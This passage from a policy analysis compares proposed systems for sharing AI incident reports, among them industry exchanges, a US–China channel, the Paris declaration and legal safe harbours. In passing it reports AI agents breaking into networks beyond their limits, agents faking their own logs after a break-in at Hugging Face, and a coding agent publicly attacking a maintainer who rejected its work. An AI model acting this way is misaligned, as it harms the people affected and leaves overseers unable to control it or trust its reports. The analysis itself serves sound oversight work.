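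Accascina compares this to ICANN, the private body that has coordinated internet names and addresses since 1998. Governments disputed ICANN's legitimacy until the United States gave up its special role in 2016. The comparison also favours SAFE, because ICANN remained the default throughout the dispute. It did so because everyone needed one set of internet names, though, and nobody needs SAFE in that way yet.

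The alliance grew to 120 organisations within weeks, with Amazon and Visa among the new members, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. But the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents SAFE as a request for comments, so companies can join and support the idea without yet having to report any incidents.

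### What the frontier developers are building

The largest AI developers can already share information through the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

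Much of this is useful before anyone is harmed. If one company finds a sequence of prompts that makes its model explain how to build a weapon, it can warn the others to test their own models. But the Forum publishes little about what its members exchange, so outsiders can't judge how often members share information or whether they would share an embarrassing incident as readily as a clever attack.

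OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the Forum's founders, are working on a second body. OpenAI confirmed this in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful models before their release. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the launch was planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA, not to be confused with SAFE).

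The fullest public account of the plan is 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting. The proposed organisation, SAFA, would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also support outside testing of models before release, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, as a US government centre already does.

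These reports don't describe a database or an office that would receive incidents. SAFA might leave collection to the Forum, build its own system, or only tell companies what to include in the reports they send elsewhere.

SAFA's planners modeled it on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms, but Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they have not said what powers SAFA would have to enforce its standards. American law in effect makes brokers join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. FINRA members must report certain events, such as a customer's written complaint of theft, within 30 days. No law would require companies to join SAFA, and no government agency would supervise it, so a company that disliked its reporting rules could leave.

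The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

Jupille and colleagues would expect companies to try their existing institution, the Forum, before creating another. One likely reason they bypassed it is that Meta, a member, had opposed the earlier plan. A smaller group can also agree on stricter rules. Someone who had worked with the Forum gave The Information another explanation, saying that companies and officials sometimes respond to public worry by founding an organisation.

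### Do SAFE and SAFA compete?

On paper, SAFE would collect and analyse incidents while SAFA would write standards. One sensible division would be for SAFA to tell frontier developers what to report and for SAFE to receive the reports.

SAFE and SAFA overlap because each would define what AI developers must report and by when. Suppose an agent from one of the three companies breaks into a supplier's network during a test and stops by itself after ten minutes, having caused no damage. SAFE's draft would require a report within four business days. If SAFA's rules covered only incidents that caused damage, the developer would not have to report it, while a SAFE member whose agent did the same thing would. This difference would give companies a reason to prefer one body over the other, regardless of how well each analyses reports.

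The two groups also have little trust in each other. None of SAFA's three founders is in the alliance, and the head of Nvidia, which helped start the alliance, was among those who opposed the earlier public-private plan. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is on the alliance's founding list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. In September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, but the complaint has some basis, because SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore who has to meet its standards.

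Suppose the industry ended up with two exchanges that did not share records. In the earlier example, a hidden fault causes an average of ten incidents a year, and analysts notice the pattern once they have seen four. If half the reports went to each exchange, the chance that at least one would notice the pattern in a given year would fall only slightly, from 99% with a single exchange to 93%. But both would notice in only 54% of years, so in about 39% of years one group of companies would know about the fault and the other would not. The main danger of a split between two large groups is that warnings in one would not reach the other, which an agreement to pass on alerts could fix without a merger.

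Some companies are well placed to arrange that. Amazon belongs to both the Forum and the alliance. Microsoft helped found the Forum, contributes testing tools to the alliance's work, and owns GitHub, one of the alliance's founding members.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is the only candidate on the list that connects the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, and it seems to be for emergencies.

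There has been little sign of progress since. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account stressed keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither statement specifies which incidents should go through the channel, how soon, or who would be on duty to answer.

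Those details matter more for a warning line than for anything else on the list. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister on a secure line, but Beijing declined, according to the Pentagon. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents avoids some of this uncertainty by setting out what a government must tell its neighbours. An AI version might cover which systems an agent has reached, whether it is still running and how to block it.

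Even a channel that worked perfectly would not replace a system for learning from incidents, because governments would use it only for the few incidents serious enough to be mistaken for an attack. They would be unlikely to call Beijing about a near miss in a test lab.

### Singapore, Paris and Manchester

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 are about sharing among larger groups of countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the first on 28 October, when he proposed a voluntary pilot. It is the closest of the three to an actual exchange, but Wong has yet to say who would host it or which countries would join.

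Twelve days later, leaders and AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) at a meeting that President Macron hosted in Paris. Its promises on incidents get weaker as they get more specific. The signatories "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alert systems "essential" and want them to build on existing arrangements for responding to incidents, including cyberattacks. On common categories, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements "to align on incident classification". On a new exchange, they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

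The signatories have not agreed to create an exchange, and they set no deadline for deciding whether they want one. In the same document, they did agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The difference is understandable, because a company can choose which test results to publish but may want to keep an incident secret.

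The declaration has a broader scope than the other plans. It covers reports from companies to governments, between governments, and between companies, and it includes "precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. A near miss in a test could therefore qualify, although most of the laws now in force would not require it to be reported.

Published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government's list has nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but includes one more company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably the better guide for countries, since it comes from a government that signed, and late additions could explain the gap. The United States, China, Google and Meta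 are on neither list, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The companies that did sign include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are planning SAFA, and Hugging Face and Cohere, which are in the alliance behind SAFE. Members of both industry groups have therefore signed the same sentence about aligning incident categories. It does not commit them to much, but neither SAFE nor SAFA has produced even this much agreement between them.

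Singapore's pilot and the Paris declaration come closest to being direct rivals among the government plans, since both could lead to a system in which countries share incident reports under common categories. For now, they look more like parallel attempts at the same thing. Finland and Norway, which said that expert talks would follow Wong's proposal, also signed the declaration. They could ask the other signatories to treat Singapore's pilot as the mechanism the declaration proposes to explore, so that nobody has to design a second one. Singapore did not sign the declaration, so someone would have to link the two deliberately.

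A third plan comes from Britain. On the day of the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. In the published speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed that it cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

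A compact of this kind would set principles, so it need not compete with an exchange. It is attractive because the G20 includes both the United States and China. However, all members have to agree on the text, which tends to make the wording vague. The G20 also has no permanent staff to run an exchange, so it would have to give the work to somebody else.

The G20 gives the Financial Stability Board, which wrote FIRE, its mandate. In 2019 the G20 also endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, although China and several other G20 members do not belong to the OECD. The OECD's incident form could likewise reach China through the G20 if Britain attached it to the compact.

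### Is there a Chinese or UN alternative?

China has proposed an international AI body but not, so far, an incident exchange. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The proposal focused mainly on access to AI for developing countries. An organisation with those countries as members could add incident sharing later, and it might appeal to governments that were not invited to Paris.

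The UN has a new scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Both discuss risks but don't collect incident reports. Accascina suggests that the two bodies ask SAFE for access to its combined findings and, in return, offer to share the lessons with countries outside the main AI markets. This would suit both sides, since the UN bodies lack data and SAFE lacks international standing. The UN would then rely on a private exchange instead of providing an alternative to it.

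### Many authors, one vocabulary

Most of the candidates want to define the categories. The OECD has its 29 criteria, SAFE has a list of reportable events, and SAFA intends to write reporting rules. Singapore wants to begin with shared categories, the Paris signatories hope to align theirs, and American agencies published their own definitions in October. If all six produced separate taxonomies, translating between each pair would take 15 mappings, while mapping the other five to the OECD's would take five.

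The term "control incident" is an early, small sign of convergence. The American guidance used it, and a few weeks later the Paris declaration, which the United States did not sign, referred to "AI control incidents". The declaration does not define the term, and its signatories may not have taken it from the American guidance, since researchers had been writing about "AI control" for years. But if Singapore's experts and SAFE's drafters also adopt it, it could become the usual name for an agent overstepping its limits before anyone has negotiated over it.

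As with CVE, a shared number for each incident might be easier to agree on than a taxonomy. The AI Incident Database comes closest to providing one, because it numbers its cases and researchers already cite those numbers. But it can number only incidents that have become public. Two authorities that each hold a confidential report on the same break-in would need someone they both trust to issue a number without publishing the details, and none of the nine projects has offered to do that.

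## What would stop an AI exchange from becoming the default?

An AI exchange is unlikely to become the default if the risks of reporting deter companies from filing candid reports, or if organisations that want to join cannot. A shared number for each incident would put almost no burden on a company, but someone suing the company could use the report behind the number in court, and a foreign government could treat the report as a reason to ban the product.

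### Reports as evidence in court

McGregor thinks liability largely explains why companies never built the network of linked databases that the AI Incident Database was meant to start. People who sue for damages must show they were harmed, and an incident record describes harm and often its cause. In an American lawsuit, they can usually demand such records through *discovery*, the stage when each party must hand over relevant documents.

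The liability risk has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the parties to roughly 2,000 other suits were waiting for the outcome. Many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which cover some of the same failures without labelling them as harm. But liability can't be the only reason companies share little, because they shared little before these lawsuits too.

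McGregor suggests that companies use their in-house lawyers as a buffer. The lawyers would study each incident and turn it into an engineering requirement that doesn't add to the company's liability. For example, engineers might learn that an agent must ask before deleting files, but not receive a document about whose files it deleted. This could make the company's own product safer, but it would do little for an exchange, because other companies need to know about the incident, which the lawyers would have left out of the requirement.

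Legal privilege can also fail. After a 2019 data breach at the American bank Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. The bank argued that the report was legally protected because it was prepared for a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it, mainly because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. A company that sends its analysis to an exchange could likewise have to give it to people suing the company, unless a statute protects it.

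GovAI recommends trials of *safe harbours*, which give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Confidential aviation reporting suggests that limited immunity can work, but the immunity protects pilots from a regulator's penalties, whereas AI companies also worry about private lawsuits. American accident investigations are a closer precedent. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report in a suit for damages, but the facts its investigators gathered can still be evidence. A law on AI incidents could make the same distinction between analysis and facts.

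Another remedy is a neutral host. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub at NIST, the US standards agency, which does not punish companies. They estimated that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. Only companies that let it share redacted versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports. This is a sensible response to companies that want to read reports without contributing any.

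The hub would be less neutral than NASA's system for pilots, however. Its staff might pass reports to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, with unspecified steps to minimise retribution, whereas NASA removes reporters' identities. Even if companies trusted the hub, it would need enough staff to read their reports. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST as the host partly because it had experience running the National Vulnerability Database, which has since fallen far behind.

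Governments could avoid some of the liability problem by following McGregor's advice to start with security incidents, since a company that reports a break-in may itself be the victim. By contrast, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's power to collect data on harmful products is still disputed. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would go further by making reporting a legal duty, with a focus on threats to national security. It classes frontier AI as "security-critical", along with aviation, civilian nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

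CVE, the list of software flaws, is good evidence that an exchange could start with security, but not that it would later expand to other harms, since CVE never did. McGregor also warns that security methods fit other kinds of incident badly. If governments treat incident reports as national security information, they will probably classify more of them, which would make sharing with China harder.

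All these protections could help companies avoid accountability. Someone harmed by a chatbot usually cannot see the company's logs and may be able to get them only by suing. If a company could keep a document out of court by sending a copy to an exchange, it might report its worst incidents for that purpose.

Protecting only the report, while requiring the company to keep the logs and produce them in court, would prevent the worst of this. GovAI separately recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Victims would still lose access to the company's own explanation of what went wrong, which might be the most useful document in the case. That loss is easier to justify for near misses, where nobody has a claim for compensation, so safe harbours should probably cover those first.

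### What a report tells a rival

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says investigators can't explain why an AI agent failed without its activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Each of these could help a competitor. A log of an agent breaking into a network shows how far it can get without human help. A competitor could also train its own model on a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem.

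The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, are already in a dispute over model copying. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the outputs of American models, and that China called the accusation groundless. Governments that share incident reports also reveal what they can detect. If American officials warned Beijing that a Chinese model was probing a particular power company, Beijing would learn that someone was watching that company's network.

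In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose a channel meant to avoid these risks. Its use would be voluntary and limited to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. Officials would send only technical facts about dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft of a model by criminals. They would not use the channel to exchange intelligence or assign blame, and they would handle attacks by either state through other channels.

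An undated one-page plan, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would cover much smaller events. Each government would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. California's damage threshold is $1 billion. The lower thresholds would produce more cases to learn from, but 48 hours is too slow for an emergency warning. Developers from both countries would also review the reports together, which would mean showing their failures to direct competitors.

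Even so, the plan involves sharing little sensitive information. A report would contain a model card (a developer's summary of what a model does and how it performed in tests), the type of failure, its impact, whether it is contained, and what happens next. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* similarly argues that the two governments could cooperate on testing military AI without sharing model weights, source code or classified data. The table shows one way to separate the incident information they could share from what they could withhold.

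| Information | Why the other country needs it | What it gives away | Safe to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, affected systems and visible effects | To recognise the incident | Little, if others can already see the effects | Yes |
| Whether the AI is still running, and how to block it | To contain the incident | Something about the developer's controls | Yes |
| The model's name and public documentation | To find other copies | Nothing new about the model | Yes |
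| The general cause | To test its own models | A weakness | Yes, after a fix |
| The commands that an agent ran | To search its own networks | A working method of attack | Only enough to recognise the intrusion |
| Reasoning traces, source code and weights | To study the cause fully | Capabilities, and material for copying the model | No |

Experts disagree about how much trust this needs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory company, said that anything substantive would come only after the two countries built mutual trust. Sun is probably right about the first three rows of the table, and Chen about the general cause and the agent's commands.

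Each side also needs its own reason to take part. Karson and Koh worry that China might demand concessions in return for joining, and think the best protection is for both governments to feel similarly threatened. There is some evidence of this, though it is weak because it comes from a US official describing Beijing's thinking. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a Chinese model, Kimi, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped Beijing see how powerful the technology was.

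A channel also fails if nobody answers. Beijing did not answer American calls in 1999, after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Karson and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies and have staff use it for routine exchanges, so that they know each other before an emergency.

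In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings to write shared definitions, exchange information and review incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. That precedent shows that regular meetings are valuable but that political disputes can interrupt them. China called off the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

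Governments can also share only what they know, and developers hold most of the evidence. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that companies were missing from the proposed alert system.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that it is much more important for the US and China to each get better at building AI safely than for both to do the same things on AI safety. On this view, a channel between them could succeed even if their rules stayed as different as before.

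### Punishment for reporting

In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa identified a heavily mutated variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. South Africa reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November, under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that requires countries to report possible health emergencies. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting new variants quickly.

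Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa had searched more thoroughly for variants and reported its findings sooner, and it lost tourism and trade as a result.

The treaty was supposed to limit such reactions. A country that refuses entry to travellers must explain its reasons to the WHO, and should not restrict travel more than necessary. The WHO advised against blanket bans and could ask governments to reconsider, but it couldn't force them to.

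A country that reported an escaped AI agent could face something similar. Other governments might bar the model, and customers might move to a competitor that had reported nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting costs a country 10 in lost business, while hiding the incident costs 25 if others find out. Hiding then costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 40%. If other countries agree to milder restrictions, so that reporting costs only 4, that threshold falls to 16%. Better detection also discourages hiding because it raises the chance of discovery.

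The large AI companies have tried to limit what recipients can do with shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards and testing models. The Forum says sharing led to concrete improvements at its member companies in the first year, but gives no examples that outsiders could check. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how companies used the information-sharing agreement were unclear.

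Governments could not accept limits as strict as these, because warnings are meant to let them act. They could agree to restrict only the affected model and to lift the restriction once the developer has fixed the fault. The Omicron case suggests that some would break such a promise in an emergency, so offering reporting countries a benefit such as technical assistance would also help.

Punishment does not always stop people from reporting what they find. South African scientists kept publishing their findings and announced two more Omicron subvariants in 2022. But they worked in a field with a strong habit of sharing data, which most AI developers don't have.

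### Rules that wait for harm

Some reports never arrive because the law doesn't ask for them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident within scope, or have governments excluded it, as they might exclude military uses?
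3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers escalation at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, officials should assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
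7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If people narrowly avoided harm, did the event reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share?

Officials would then escalate the incident, send an alert or take no international action. In a trial on ten incidents, the criteria led to escalation for five, an alert for two and no international action for three. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its work.

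The third criterion is the largest departure from current law. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly don't require a developer to report until harm is confirmed. But if thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft and never learn what they do with the copy. By the time someone connects the theft to an injury, it may be too late to prevent more. The International Health Regulations address this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Under the third criterion, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control, even though it injured nobody.

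Gomez and colleagues also found that developers can see most of the early warnings but have the least incentive to report them, which is an argument for making reporting compulsory. However, Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them instead.

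Harm that builds up gradually is harder to report. Users of the Grok chatbot were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour at the peak. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reporting each conversation would be useless, so Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate and reporting unusual increases. Companies would have to measure the same thing, which they don't yet do.

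The trial was small, and the team that designed the criteria also chose and judged the cases. The team escalated both the Grok images and the ChatGPT cases as clusters, although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm on the numerical scale. Other assessors might have decided differently.

GovAI would also require companies to report near misses, and would include incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary channels, and that very broad duties would bury serious reports among trivial ones. It adds that companies will share less if joining a voluntary forum can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, but its concern about volume is reasonable. A short compulsory list like the third criterion, with voluntary reporting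 for other near misses, would address most of that concern.

An exchange that relied only on voluntary reports would probably miss too much. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports, because each can help fill gaps in the others.

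Even with more reports, companies would still be explaining their own failures. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent AI incidents through independent research, company statements, the victims of break-ins and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. It wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and better ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them. CSET also favours an independent investigation agency, like those that investigate transport accidents.

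The Hugging Face case supports this recommendation, since outside investigators found that the agents had faked some of their logs. But that investigation was voluntary and limited, and it left important questions unanswered. Independent investigators would also make an exchange's records more useful abroad, because a foreign regulator has more reason to trust their findings than a company's own account.

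### Clubs and outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange has six members, all American companies. Its scope is narrow so that the engineers working on a problem get information they can use. The Forum says it is working to include other frontier developers and exploring how to share information with governments.

Until then, outsiders, including some very important ones, don't get the members' warnings. According to Brown, Bessent said that many Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, and that people could import them anywhere without guardrails. Many of the systems that fail in other countries could therefore come from developers who aren't members. The same problem would arise if allied governments shared incidents only with each other.

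Outsiders who cannot join have a reason to build their own exchange, which makes a later merger harder. In the earlier model of a common reporting scheme, a shared rival raised the membership needed to attract outsiders from 40% of jurisdictions to 70%. An exchange that delays admitting new members may therefore need a much larger share of jurisdictions before anyone else wants to join.

The main argument for clubs is that small groups are easier to start. Experiments with gradually growing groups partly support this, and Karson and Koh prefer a two-country channel because it requires less coordination and involves fewer competing political agendas. A universal exchange might spend years negotiating definitions while incidents went unreported.

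To avoid provoking a rival, a club can act early by sending urgent warnings to non-members and using categories that others already know. Karson and Koh suggest basing the US–China form on existing work, including the OECD's framework and the AI Incident Database. That would make it easier for other countries to connect to the channel later, even if they had no part in designing it.

The nuclear exchange is an encouraging precedent, because it began among Western countries and the Soviet Union later joined without first building a rival. Karson and Koh would also allow more countries to join the US–China channel, but they set no date. Publishing a date and clear conditions for joining would give other countries a better reason to wait instead of building a rival.
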